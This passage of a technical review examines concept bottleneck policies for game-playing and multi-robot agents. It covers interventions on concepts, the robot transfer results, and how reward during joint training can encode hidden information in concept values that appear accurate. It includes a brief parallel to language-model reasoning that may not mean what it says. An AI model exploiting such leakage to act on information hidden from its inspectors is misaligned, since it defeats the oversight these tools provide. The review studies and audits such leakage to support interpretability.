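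There is good evidence that f used the concepts as their names suggest. When Zabounidis and colleagues fixed Strategy at "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side to intercept. Setting Range to "yes" made an agent far more likely to try a tag. Giving both defenders the same Target lowered their win rate, as expected if each defender pursues the opponent specified by its Target.

### From simulation to real robots

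Zabounidis and colleagues then ran the two-against-two policies on four small wheeled robots in a six-foot-square area, without further training. A motion-capture system supplied their positions and orientations. The robots accelerated and turned differently from the simulated ones, and a tagged robot had to drive out of the area instead of vanishing, so it could get in the way.

The baseline won the most games, 7 of 20, while the two concept policies won 5 and 2. But it had learned to drive in circles while constantly tagging, whatever the attackers did, so a change in how they moved would not hurt it. Judged by win rate alone, it would have looked like the most robust of the three policies. Zabounidis and colleagues noticed the problem by watching it play.

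The concept values showed that the policy without a residual had failed because of its concept predictor. The predicted Target was wrong 92% of the time, although there were only two opponents to choose from, and the typical error in Orientation rose from about 18 degrees in simulation to about 107 on the robots. When the program supplied the true values, the same action selector, f, won 19 of 20 games, so f had transferred to the robots without trouble. An ordinary network would not have let anyone separate the predictor's performance from the action selector's so clearly.

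The jump from 0.25 to 0.95 is weaker evidence that people could supervise such robots, because a program made the corrections rather than a person. The program computed distances and angles from the motion-capture data at every step. It also had access to the script the attackers were following, which a defender may be unable to identify early in a game. Anyone with that program could do without the learned predictor. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the real game was also easier for a well-informed defender, since the attackers could not move or turn as fast as in simulation.

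Correcting only some of the concepts gave mixed results. In the next table, the first two columns of figures show policies built with only the listed concepts and no residual. The last two show the policy with all five concepts when the program corrected only the listed ones. Without corrections, that policy had a win rate of 0.83 in simulation and 0.25 on the robots.

| Concepts | Trained on these, 2 v 2 | Trained on these, 3 v 3 | Only these corrected, simulated | Only these corrected, real |
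|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| All except Strategy | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Orientation and Position | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

Orientation and Position are nearly sufficient by themselves, and the policy fails without them. Surprisingly, replacing predicted values with true ones sometimes made play worse. In simulation, correcting Orientation and Position lowered the win rate from 0.83 to 0.78. On the robots, correcting Range and Target as well lowered it from 0.80 to 0.60. Zabounidis and colleagues offer two explanations. Corrected robots move differently, and the predictor got Strategy wrong more often in the new situations. Correcting only Orientation and Position also led to more collisions.

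Both drops are small enough to be due to chance (the second is from 16 wins to 12). The mechanism is still plausible, because f was trained on full sets of predicted values and may never have received a true value for one concept alongside the usual errors in the others. A person who corrects one concept on a moving robot cannot assume that the correction will improve the result.

The last row of the table also affects how to interpret the result for the policy with a residual, whose wins fell from 2 in 20 to none after correction. Zabounidis and colleagues conjecture that the residual carried information distorted by the move to real robots, which nobody could correct. The missing corrections to Orientation and Position would explain the failure just as well. This policy had only Range, Strategy and Target to correct, and correcting those same three did not help the policy without a residual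 either, which went from 5 wins to 4. Isolating the residual's effect would require testing a policy that has one alongside all five concepts.

### Bottleneck or extra labels?

The concept policies differ from the baseline in two ways. Their actions have to pass through named values, and their training includes labels that the baseline never received. The table rearranges the simulated results to separate the effects of these two differences. Each cell gives the win rate with two robots per team, then with three.

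| Labelled concepts | With a residual | Without a residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19, 0.16 | – |
| Range, Strategy, Target | 0.51, 0.55 | 0.23, 0.27 |
| All five | not tested | 0.83, 0.74 |

With three labelled concepts, removing the residual halved the win rate. The bottleneck hurt performance there because the three concepts leave out what a defender needs most. Adding labels helped in both columns, although the difference between 0.19 and 0.51 is uncertain with only two seeds. These limited results suggest that the improvement came from the labels rather than the bottleneck.

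No model in the study combined the concept loss on all five concepts with an unrestricted path to the action (the empty cell in the last row). Testing one would settle whether the bottleneck itself improves performance. If that model also won about 80% of its games, the bottleneck would not be responsible for the performance, though it would still make the policy easier to inspect.

Another, simpler control would have been to give the baseline distances and angles as extra inputs, since they can be computed from the coordinates that every agent already observes. The baseline had to learn this geometry from reward alone, in 10 million steps, while the concept policy was given the correct values during training. This difference may explain much of the gap between 0.19 and 0.83.

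### Overwriting concepts about teammates

Grupen and colleagues wanted to find out what a team had learned more than they wanted to improve it. Their Concept Bottleneck Policies have no residual, and each agent trains its own network with PPO plus a concept loss. The agents play in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent grid games. Each agent observes its own position and orientation and an image of the 5 × 5 cells around it. From these observations, its network predicts concepts about the agent, the other agents and the objects in the game. The simulator provides the concept labels. With a suitable weight on the concept loss, these agents earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO agents.

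The method overwrites one concept, for instance with zero, and measures the change in average return:

effect = E[return with the predicted value] − E[return with the overwritten value]

In a cooking game, two agents fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. One kitchen has ingredients and tools on both sides, so the agents can cooperate or each run their own half. Grupen and colleagues trained ten policies and tested each over 100 episodes with five seeds, overwriting everything an agent's network predicted about its teammate. In one team, an agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other handled dishes and deliveries, and the team's reward collapsed under the intervention. In another, the agents cooked separately on opposite sides, and the reward did not fall. Both teams could do the task, so reward alone would not have distinguished them.

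Averaging the effect of overwriting teammate concepts over many policies measures how much cooperation a kitchen requires. Where a counter divided the room and the agents had to pass items across it, overwriting these concepts brought the reward close to zero for every policy. In kitchens where passing items was efficient but not necessary, the reward fell a good deal but not to zero.

Grupen and colleagues overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time in a team that cooperated. Only overwriting the teammate's orientation lowered the reward. To check whether this happened just because the replacement value was an unusual input for the network, they tried values typical of directions the teammate often faced and of directions it rarely faced. The reward dropped in both cases. When they trained new policies without the orientation concept, the agents came to rely on whether the teammate was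 holding soup. Grupen and colleagues conclude that teams settle on narrow conventions, which may be one reason such agents often fail with unfamiliar partners.

Overwriting the value labelled "teammate's orientation" might lower the reward even if the agent made no use of its teammate, an explanation that deserves a test. A teammate is often outside the 5 × 5 window, and these policies have no memory, so the value can then be only a guess based on the agent's own position and whatever is in view. Overwriting that guess might remove information about the agent's own situation. Checking that each replacement value is a familiar one does not rule this out. Grupen and colleagues found that replacing all concepts with their true values lowered the reward only slightly, which suggests that little hidden information was present, but they ran that check in a different game.

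The same method can find an agent that contributes nothing. Overwriting a useful agent's concepts about its own position and orientation should reduce the team's reward. The reward fell sharply in a kitchen where both agents worked and stayed the same in one where an agent never moved. It dropped a little in a kitchen where only one agent was productive but the two shared a workspace. This last result shows a limit of the test, since an idle agent that starts to wander after an intervention could get in its partner's way and look more useful than it was. Counting deliveries or steps would be a simpler way to identify a motionless agent.

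Interventions during training can also show roles as they form. In Capture the Flag, with two agents on each team, the red team went from losing to winning around the 55th checkpoint. At that point, one red agent depended on the concepts describing itself, one blue agent and the red flag, as a defender would. The other depended on the concepts for both flags and all the other agents, which is consistent with being an attacker. Recordings of the game confirmed these roles. This is only one training run, and the roles could have been identified from the recordings alone. The method would be more useful in games too long or crowded to watch.

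### Free riders in Clean Up

In the game Clean Up, agents earn reward by harvesting apples, but apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a polluted river. Each agent would do best to let the others clean. Grupen and colleagues wanted to map which agents relied on whose work, but single interventions were misleading. When they overwrote certain concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 changed together, and the two stood idle more often and closer to each other. These changes suggested that the two had been cooperating.

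To look further, Grupen and colleagues overwrote every concept of every agent in turn and recorded each agent's average reward. This gives a table X with one row per intervention. They then tried to reconstruct each row Xᵢ from a weighted combination of the other rows:

minimise ‖Xᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼXⱼ‖² + α Σⱼ |βⱼ|, with j ≠ i

The second term pushes most of the weights β to exactly zero. Each remaining weight becomes a graph edge linking two interventions with similar consequences.

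The graph had no edge between the concepts that agents 1 and 2 had about each other, but it had a strong edge between agent 1's concepts of the nearest pollution and of agent 4's orientation. The same edge appeared when Grupen and colleagues built the graph from idle time or from distances between agents. They interpret this to mean that agent 4 regularly left the apple patch to clean the river, and that agent 1 used agent 4's direction and the state of the pollution to time its own move to the apples that grew in the vacated area. Overwriting either concept disrupted agent 1's routine and made it run into agent 2. Agent 1 was therefore free riding on agent 4's cleaning, with agent 2 only an obstacle to its movement.

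This account fits the recordings, but the graph supports only part of it. An edge means that two interventions had similar results, not that one agent depends on another. Grupen and colleagues explain the method with an invented game that shows the difference. Agent 1 chooses one of two levers, then agent 2 does the same, and each earns 1 for the right choice. If both are right, agent 1 goes on to choose between two doors for another 1. With no interventions, agent 1 earns 2. Randomising agent 2's lever reduces that to 1.5, because half the time agent 1 never reaches the doors. Randomising agent 1's choice of door also reduces it to 1.5. The graph links these two interventions, and Grupen and colleagues correctly infer that agent 1's success at the doors depends on agent 2.

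But it depends just as much on agent 1's own lever. Randomising that lever halves both of agent 1's payments, which reduces its reward to 1, and the graph shows no link between the lever and the door. A missing edge therefore does not prove independence. In Clean Up, the missing edge between agents 1 and 2 is weak evidence that they were not cooperating. The recordings, which show a collision, are stronger evidence.

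### Team concepts without labels

Labelled concepts take more work as teams grow, because each agent needs values for every other agent, and a full set of interventions has to cover every concept of every agent. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that models built to be interpretable have limited scope in complex multi-agent tasks, and that researchers should explain ordinary trained networks instead. Two recent projects led from Nanjing University keep the concept layer but drop the labels. Both use five seeds on StarCraft II battles in which each agent controls one unit, and on a grid game about gathering food.

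In Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the concepts sit outside the policies. Each agent learns its own action values, and during training a "mixer" combines them into one value for the team, using information about the whole battlefield. Ge and colleagues put 16 concepts into this mixer:

Q_team = Σₖ αₖQ̂ₖ + b(s)

Here Q̂ₖ combines the agents' values according to how active concept k is, αₖ is its weight, and b(s) depends only on the state. They report win rates on the hardest maps that are nearly 20% higher on average than those of the best earlier methods.

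Training adjusts the concepts only to reduce errors in the predicted team value, so nothing ties them to a human idea. Ge and colleagues suggest that an expert who knows a concept is active could raise its predicted probability from 0.1 to 1, but they report no such experiment. An expert also has no way to know whether a concept is active if it has no definition. Intervening could not change a trained agent's behaviour anyway, because after training each agent acts on its own values, without the mixer. Overwriting one of the mixer's concepts would change only the estimate of how well the team is doing.

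*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the concepts back into the agents. Each agent has 16 concept slots, and each slot is a vector of 16 numbers that blends an "active" and an "inactive" version of the concept. A decoder has to reconstruct the agent's observation from the slots, which keeps them tied to what the agent observes. The policies won more battles than the comparison methods, most clearly on the hardest maps.

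The slots are a bottleneck only in a loose sense, because they hold 256 numbers in total, computed from a vector of 64, and so need not filter out anything. Sun and colleagues name the slots after training by checking which slot most affects the reconstruction of each feature, such as "enemy 1" or "own state". The procedure matches every feature to a different slot even when the fit is poor, and in the example they analyse it leaves five of the 16 slots without a name. Some slots do behave in line with their names. Over one episode, the activity of the slot matched to enemy 1 fell as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died.

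Sun and colleagues also intervened in a battle of three units against five, which the unmodified team always won. They switched off one slot at a time and played ten episodes for each slot.

| Slot matched to | Win rate when switched off | Win rate when always on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Direction of movement | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
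| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If we apply Grupen and colleagues' reasoning about the kitchens here, the last two rows would mean that these units fight almost independently. Sun and colleagues, however, describe them as coordinating closely, partly because the weight one agent's network gave to a teammate rose from about 0.50 to 0.54 while that teammate chased an enemy.

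The intervention cannot distinguish between these readings, because each agent also receives a summary computed from the whole team's concepts. That summary can still contain information about a teammate when that teammate's slot is off. In the kitchens, an agent's own concept values were the only input to its action selector, so overwriting the teammate concepts removed everything the network had explicitly predicted about the partner. A comparable test in StarCraft would also have to block the teammates' contribution to the summary.

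## How reward can push hidden information through concepts

The shared summary in the StarCraft agents is a visible path around the concepts. A policy without such a path can still act on hidden information, because the number that represents a concept can carry more information than its label describes. Joint training will tend to encode extra information in these numbers when that raises reward.

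### Two pulls on one value

Joint training of a policy minimises

L = L_RL + λL_C

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss and L_C the concept loss. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, L_C is a sum over concepts, with squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for yes/no statements. If ĉ is the predicted concept value, a weight θ in the concept predictor changes according to

∂L/∂θ = (∂L_RL/∂ĉ + λ ∂L_C/∂ĉ) × ∂ĉ/∂θ

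In the simplest policy-gradient method, the reward term L_RL for one step is −A ln f(a | ĉ), where f is the action selector and A is the advantage of the action a. The true label appears only in L_C.

If a high value for "the ball is above the paddle" makes f more likely to move up, the reward term raises that value whenever moving up has a positive advantage, whether or not the ball is above the paddle. The concept loss pulls the value back towards its label, and the value settles where the two pulls balance. With squared error, the pull of the concept loss is 2λ(ĉ − c), which is zero when the value equals its label. Even a weak pull from reward therefore moves the value off its label. With λ = 10, a pull of 0.5 moves it by 0.5/20 = 0.025.

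Leakage arises when the value's offset differs between states that have the same label, because f's output can then differ between them too. An offset that was the same in every state would be harmless. Raising λ shrinks the offsets, but larger weights in f can compensate.

Grupen's thesis keeps concept accuracy out of the reward, so PPO computes its advantages from the game's reward alone. If accuracy were rewarded, an agent might learn to stay where concepts are easy to predict. But the game's reward can still push hidden information through the concepts.

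### A concept that is always true

In this invented example, the concept "the ball is moving towards me" is true in every state. The best action depends on a hidden bit, such as whether the opponent's paddle is high or low, and the two cases are equally common. The agent earns a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. An agent that receives only the true concept value has to guess, so its expected reward is 0.5.

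Now let the predictor output 0.99 when the opponent's paddle is high and 0.95 when it is low. Both values round to "true", so accuracy is still 100%. But f can distinguish 0.99 from 0.95 and choose the right action, which raises the expected reward to 1.0. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010 for the first output and −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051 for the second. On average, that is about 0.031 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) more than the loss of a predictor that always outputs 1. Leaking the paddle's position lowers the joint loss if 0.031λ is less than the 0.5 gained in reward, so for any λ below about 16.

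A finer code is cheaper still:

| Outputs for the two cases | Extra concept loss | Leaking pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.031 | 16 |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 0.0055 | 90 |
| 0.9999 and 0.999 | 0.00055 | 900 |

If f receives probabilities, it needs larger weights to use the finer codes, because the gap between the two outputs shrinks from 0.04 (0.99 versus 0.95) to 0.0009 (0.9999 versus 0.999). If f receives the raw scores from which the network computes the probabilities, the gap grows from about 1.7 (4.6 versus 2.9) to about 2.3 (9.2 versus 6.9).

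These thresholds depend on the scale of the reward, and PPO implementations often rescale the advantages, so the values are not suitable as general settings. The calculation shows that the joint loss is lower with a leak, but not that training will find one. If g gave exactly the same output in both cases and f ignored small differences, neither could improve by changing alone. However, a randomly initialised network will rarely start that way, and there is usually some small difference that training can amplify.

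### What rounding removes

If the policy rounds the concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, both outputs become 1, the hidden bit is lost, and the expected reward falls back to 0.5. To send the bit through this concept, g would have to output "false" in half the states, and accuracy would drop to 50%, which is easy to notice.

Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation carries no reward gradient through it to g. A designer who still wants joint training can substitute an approximate slope, but then reward can shape the rounded values again.

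A policy with more concepts has more places to hide the bit. Suppose the list includes a second concept that is also always true and that f does not need. The predictor could mark it false whenever the opponent's paddle is low. Each wrong value adds at least −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 to the concept loss, or 0.35 on average, so this leak improves the training objective only if λ is below about 1.4. With rounding, the leak adds roughly eleven times as much concept loss as the 0.99/0.95 code.

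But the errors can be rare if the bit rarely matters. If it matters in 2% of states, g has to be wrong in only 1% of all states. The spare concept would then be 99% accurate, and the average accuracy across 20 concepts would fall by just 0.05 percentage points.

Even an accurate list of concept values can convey more than the concepts' names suggest. Ten irrelevant yes/no concepts can divide the states into as many as 1,024 groups, and some of those groups may happen to correlate with the hidden bit. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested meaningless concepts, each defined by a random plane through the space of images. A modest number of these concepts, rounded to 0 or 1, captured more about the images than they had expected. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts two sources of leakage, the use of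 irrelevant concepts and extra information inside the values. Under the definition used here, correct values cannot leak, but a person can still be misled about why f uses them.

### One concept doing the work of ten

The evidence that joint training pushes hidden information through concepts comes from supervised learning. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays from Koh and colleagues, using only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over five random initialisations.

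| Training | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Predicting from the tenth concept alone gave an error of 0.80 with the concept's true value and 0.44 with the jointly trained model's value. Koh and colleagues measured about the same error, 0.441, for a network without concepts. Adding the other nine concepts lowered the joint model's error only to 0.42, so the value labelled with one medical finding must have contained most of what the network could extract from the x-ray.

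The last column shows how a fuller concept list can hide leakage. With all ten true values, the error is only 0.16, and every trained model has a much higher error. A joint model may still leak in this setting, but its error is no longer evidence of the leak.

Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect in a case where they knew exactly what was missing. They generated three independent numbers and had a model predict whether at least two were positive. The model had labelled concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but none for the third. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

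The two true concept values can give an AUC of at most 0.875. Among the first two numbers, half the positive examples have two positive signs and half have one, while half the negative examples have one and half have none. A quarter of the pairs of a positive and a negative example are therefore tied, and the rest are ranked correctly. The jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

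According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura blamed leakage on bottlenecks that are too small and added unlabelled concepts to hold the missing information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled unit, it did not reliably encode the third sign. Its AUC for that sign was 0.4 ± 0.4 across trials, and it sometimes contained information about the first two signs instead.

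This suggests that joint training is most likely to cause leakage when the list of a policy's concepts is incomplete. If the list for Pong leaves out the ball's direction, the agent can earn more reward when the ball's "height" also encodes that direction.

### A frozen predictor can leak too

Reward cannot change a frozen predictor, but the predictor's values can still carry information beyond the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. They then froze the predictor and trained a second network to decide from its two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept values are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but the second network reached 69%.

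A predictor's output can carry more than a "yes" or "no" because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between the two, and that distance varies among images on the same side. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone was enough to predict whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

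Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, show the mechanism in a simpler setting. They placed four clusters of points on a plane and chose the labels so that the concept gives no help with the task. Suppose the predictor computes its score from the vertical position alone:

| Centre of cluster | Concept | Task answer | Predicted probability |
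|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The probabilities here follow from that simplified predictor. Each is on the correct side of 0.5, but together they identify the cluster and therefore the task answer. In the actual experiment, task accuracy was 0.856 with real-valued concepts and 0.495 with binarised ones. Lockhart and colleagues also repeated the digit experiment, with what they say were 3 and 4 as the missing digits, and got 0.673 and 0.505 respectively.

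They do not recommend rounding every concept, because a probability near 0.5 can be useful to f. In another of their data sets, the concept is impossible to determine when the task answer is 0, and only then. Accuracy there was 0.997 with real-valued concepts and 0.519 with rounded ones. A game-playing agent could benefit in the same way by staying near the middle when it cannot tell where the ball is going.

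Their compromise is to run the predictor many times with random units switched off, round each output, and pass on the fraction of runs that round to 1. Accuracy was 0.952 on the ambiguous data and 0.502 on the digits, so this method kept most of the useful uncertainty and removed the leak. Averaging the outputs without rounding them first did not remove the leak, since accuracy on the digits was still 0.649.

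Under a strict definition, uncertainty is also leakage, because the true concept value does not contain it. But it is much less misleading than a hidden code for the opponent's paddle, because a person who reads 0.5 as "cannot tell" understands roughly what f receives.

### A loss that never asks for a bottleneck

These results have a common cause, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025). The concept loss requires each part of the network's internal representation to be *sufficient* for its concept, meaning that the concept can be recovered from it, but not *minimal*, meaning that it contains nothing else. In the worst case, one part could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss.

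Hidden information is easiest to see in representations with many dimensions, but the toy case shows that a single number can carry it. Values of 0.99 and 0.95 both read as "true", and the concept loss is nearly the same for each.

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty for information beyond the label. A small extra function predicts the representation from the true concept, and training penalises the difference between the two. For a yes/no concept, the target is a score of +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. The network also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score during training. With weight γ, the extra term for a true concept comes to

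γ × (score − 3)² / 2

In the toy case, this term pulls both scores, 4.6 and 2.9, towards 3. The noise also makes any remaining gap hard to use. Even with the original gap of about 1.7, f would choose the right action only about 80% of the time. If we ignore the ordinary concept loss, the best gap for γ = 10 is about 0.08, and the expected reward would be about 0.52 instead of 1.0. Some leakage remains because, for a very small gap, the gain in reward is proportional to the gap while the penalty is proportional to its square. Under the joint loss, a finer code could avoid the penalty by using smaller differences between scores, but here the noise would hide those differences from f.

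The method comes from supervised learning, and nobody appears to have tried it on a concept bottleneck policy.

### What experiments on policies have shown

In reinforcement learning, the most systematic evidence about λ comes from *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ, from 0.01 to 10, and compared their reward with that of ordinary PPO. For λ ≤ 0.5, the concept policies matched PPO in every environment. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and at λ ≥ 5 it dropped to zero everywhere except in the basic kitchen. At these values, the gradient of the concept loss was so large that reward could hardly influence the policy. At λ = 10, some agents in the divided kitchen made no progress on the task.

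These numbers do not apply to other systems. Zabounidis and colleagues used a weight of 10 in the tag game, where their best policy won about 80% of its simulated games. In the supervised experiments, Margeloiu and colleagues used a weight of 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

Grupen concludes from the match with PPO that the list of concepts was sufficient for the task. The match does not establish this, because the one-concept x-ray models also matched, or nearly matched, a network without concepts, even though their lists were plainly insufficient. A small λ similarly allows a policy to pass hidden information through its concepts, so equal reward could come from a complete list or from leakage.

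For a second, more informative comparison in the thesis, Grupen trained a version in which the reward gradient stops at the concept layer, so that only the labels shape g. He ran this test only in the basic kitchen, where this version earned about as much reward as the jointly trained one. If reward had been pushing valuable information into the concepts, blocking the gradient should have lowered performance. But the basic kitchen is the easiest environment, and its concepts describe nearly everything that matters, so leaked information could have added little.

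Leakage is more likely in the policies that Grupen trained without the teammate's orientation as a concept. These policies came to rely on "has soup" instead. He reads this as a switch to a different cue, but the "has soup" value could also have started to encode the orientation, as two concept values encoded the missing third sign in Mahinpei and colleagues' work. Retraining the policies on the shortened concept list with the reward gradient blocked would help to separate these explanations.

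Reward changed the meaning of a concept in at least one system, GRAIL, where "on the ladder" became biased towards the top platform. Each relation in GRAIL depends only on the offset between two objects, so it could not have encoded anything else in the scene. GRAIL therefore shows that reward can distort a concept's meaning, but not that it can make a concept carry hidden information.

The rest is inferred from supervised learning, and policies could leak more or less than supervised models do. Noisy advantage estimates may make a very fine code harder to learn than it is with correct answers, but policies often train for tens of millions of steps, which may give them time to learn it. The critic may add to the leakage if it shares the concept layer, as it did in the tag game. It has to predict the return, which depends partly on the time remaining, so its gradients could make a value labelled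 "an opponent is within range" also encode that time. Nobody has measured the size of these effects. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* also leaves open whether arranging the concepts as a graph would cause leakage.

A similar concern applies to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Rewarding only the answer does not test whether the written steps mean what they appear to mean.

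### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that designers should not try to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that predicts only from an incomplete list cannot be accurate, and people will not use an inaccurate model. Designers must therefore either give up on concept models for most real tasks or let some unlabelled information through in a controlled way.

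He calls the controlled kind *benign leakage*. It requires splitting each representation into a part that carries the concept and a remainder R, and it has two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the remainder supplies whatever the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I(Y; R | C) is the information that R gives about the answer Y beyond what the true concepts C already give, and X is the full input. *Localisation* means that everything the concept contributes to the answer is in the part that an intervention overwrites. In the toy case, the hidden bit and the concept share one number. Overwriting 0.95 with 1 erases the bit, so the reward drops from 1.0 to 0.5 even though 1 is the correct concept value. With benign leakage, the bit would be stored elsewhere and survive the intervention.

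To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term, L_int, which is the task loss after replacing every concept with its true value. He tested it on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model also had 500 unlabelled units, which he counts as leakage and which are a residual in this report's terminology.

| | Independent training | 500 extra units with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
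| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Top five inputs shared with an independent model | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

The last row compares the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The model with 500 extra units relied most on nearly the same concepts as a model without them. The overlap was almost as large as between two independent models that differed only in random seed. Without L_int, it fell to 2.01. The model also responded well to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this model should count as interpretable if the independent model does, and that the same partial explanation is better coming from an accurate model than from an inaccurate one.

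He does not claim that leakage is harmless. In his experiments, several leaky models became almost impossible to correct when the concept list was incomplete, until he added L_int. He also considers it a legitimate concern that leakage may help a model exploit shortcuts, but he sets this aside because shortcuts affect all deep networks, not just those with concepts.

The defence is convincing when accuracy is the main goal and people mostly want to supply corrections. It is weaker evidence that a person can tell what the model relies on. The five largest weights may be on familiar concepts while hundreds of small weights on unlabelled units decide many cases. Those units presumably account for much of the 26-point gap in accuracy, and inspecting the five largest weights would not show a reader what the units encode.

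The issue he sets aside is the central one for a policy. A CoinRun agent could have "distance to the coin" as a concept and the position of the end wall in its residual. On the training levels, both lead to the same place, so L_int does not favor either. The agent could have accurate concepts and high reward, and still run to the wall once the coin is moved.

### What each guard leaves open

| Guard | Blocks | Leaves open |
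|---|---|---|
| Frozen predictor | Reward gradients into g | Extra information already in real-valued outputs |
| Alternating training | Reward gradients into g while f trains | The same, and reward still affects which states receive labels |
| Binarised concepts | Small differences within a value | Rare errors in spare concepts |
| Fixed relation functions | Changes to what a relation means | Detector errors and correct but irrelevant relations |
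| Whitening | Linear correlation between units | Nonlinear dependence and reward gradients |
| Information penalty | Most information beyond the label | Small leaks that earn enough reward |

Freezing the predictor is the simplest way to prevent reward from changing the concepts, and binarising its outputs as well stops the passive leak in the digit experiment, but f then loses the predictor's uncertainty. Rounding also suits numeric concepts less well. A predictor could encode the hidden bit by outputting a ball height of 80.1 or 79.9. Rounding to whole pixels would remove that difference but still leave the policy with hundreds of possible heights.

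In Ye and colleagues' alternating training, reward affects g only by changing which states the agent visits and which states the annotator labels. This could make g more accurate in some situations than in others, but the training cannot directly reward g for a wrong value.

Fixed relation functions, as in SCoBots, give the strongest guarantee about what concepts mean. But if a learned detector supplies the positions, the guarantee covers only how the relations are computed from the detector's output. It also doesn't prevent f from relying on the wrong relation, as the Pong agent did.

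Whitening is the weakest of these safeguards. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened model to decide whether a digit was less than 4, with labels for the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" but no label for "is a 3". The units passed the standard purity checks, but each one still predicted all three concepts.

None of these methods controls what passes through a residual, because f can read the hidden bit from it directly. Memory can also carry hidden information, and is easier to overlook. If the network has a recurrent layer before the concepts, as in the tag game, a concept value can carry information from earlier frames that a person can't see in the current one. If the memory is inside f, even a binarised concept can transmit a message over time. For example, a predictor could give one wrong value at the start of half of all 100-step episodes, and f could remember it until the end, while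 the concept remained 99.5% accurate.

A guard against leakage cannot add a missing concept to the list. When the list is incomplete, an effective guard takes away the reward that the policy gained through the leak, and an engineer may be tempted to remove the guard. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the loss as a sign that a concept may be missing. If real-valued concepts perform much better than binarised ones, the values probably contain useful information that the listed concepts don't cover, and an expert can try to identify it and add it to the list.

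## Testing a trained policy for hidden information

A model can pass every ordinary check of its concepts and still depend on hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers that differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss. Both predicted the concepts and the task label with an accuracy of 1.000. When the classifiers were given the true concept values instead of their own predictions, one kept the same task accuracy and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

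An auditor therefore has to change the concept values and watch the policy play, or measure what the values contain. A sensible order is:

| Test | True labels needed | Sign of hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| Replace predictions with true values | At every step of play | Return falls |
| Round the predictions | None | Return falls |
| Shuffle or remove irrelevant concepts | None | Return falls |
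| Train a second policy on true values | Throughout its training | The audited policy earns more |
| Estimate mutual information | For a sample of recorded states | Predictions add information that true values lack |

### Replacing predictions with true values

The auditor runs the policy but overwrites every predicted concept with its true value at every step. If the action selector f depends on extra information in the predictions, f loses that information and the return should fall.

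A low return might also mean that f is too simple to play well even with correct concepts. To allow for this in supervised learning, Parisini and colleagues train a fresh copy of the label predictor on true values and compute

intervention score = accuracy of the fresh copy − accuracy of the original

with both using true values. For a policy, return takes the place of accuracy. If the original f earns 60 with true concepts and a fresh one earns 90, the score is 30.

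A poor result does not prove leakage if the policy's action selector was trained on predicted values. Parisini and colleagues consider such a result proof, though they don't consider a good result proof that leakage is absent. Suppose a Pong predictor always places the ball 10 pixels too high, and f has learned to aim 10 pixels lower. Given the true height, f would send the paddle to the wrong place and the return would fall. But the constant offset contains no hidden information, since anyone who knows the true height can work out the prediction.

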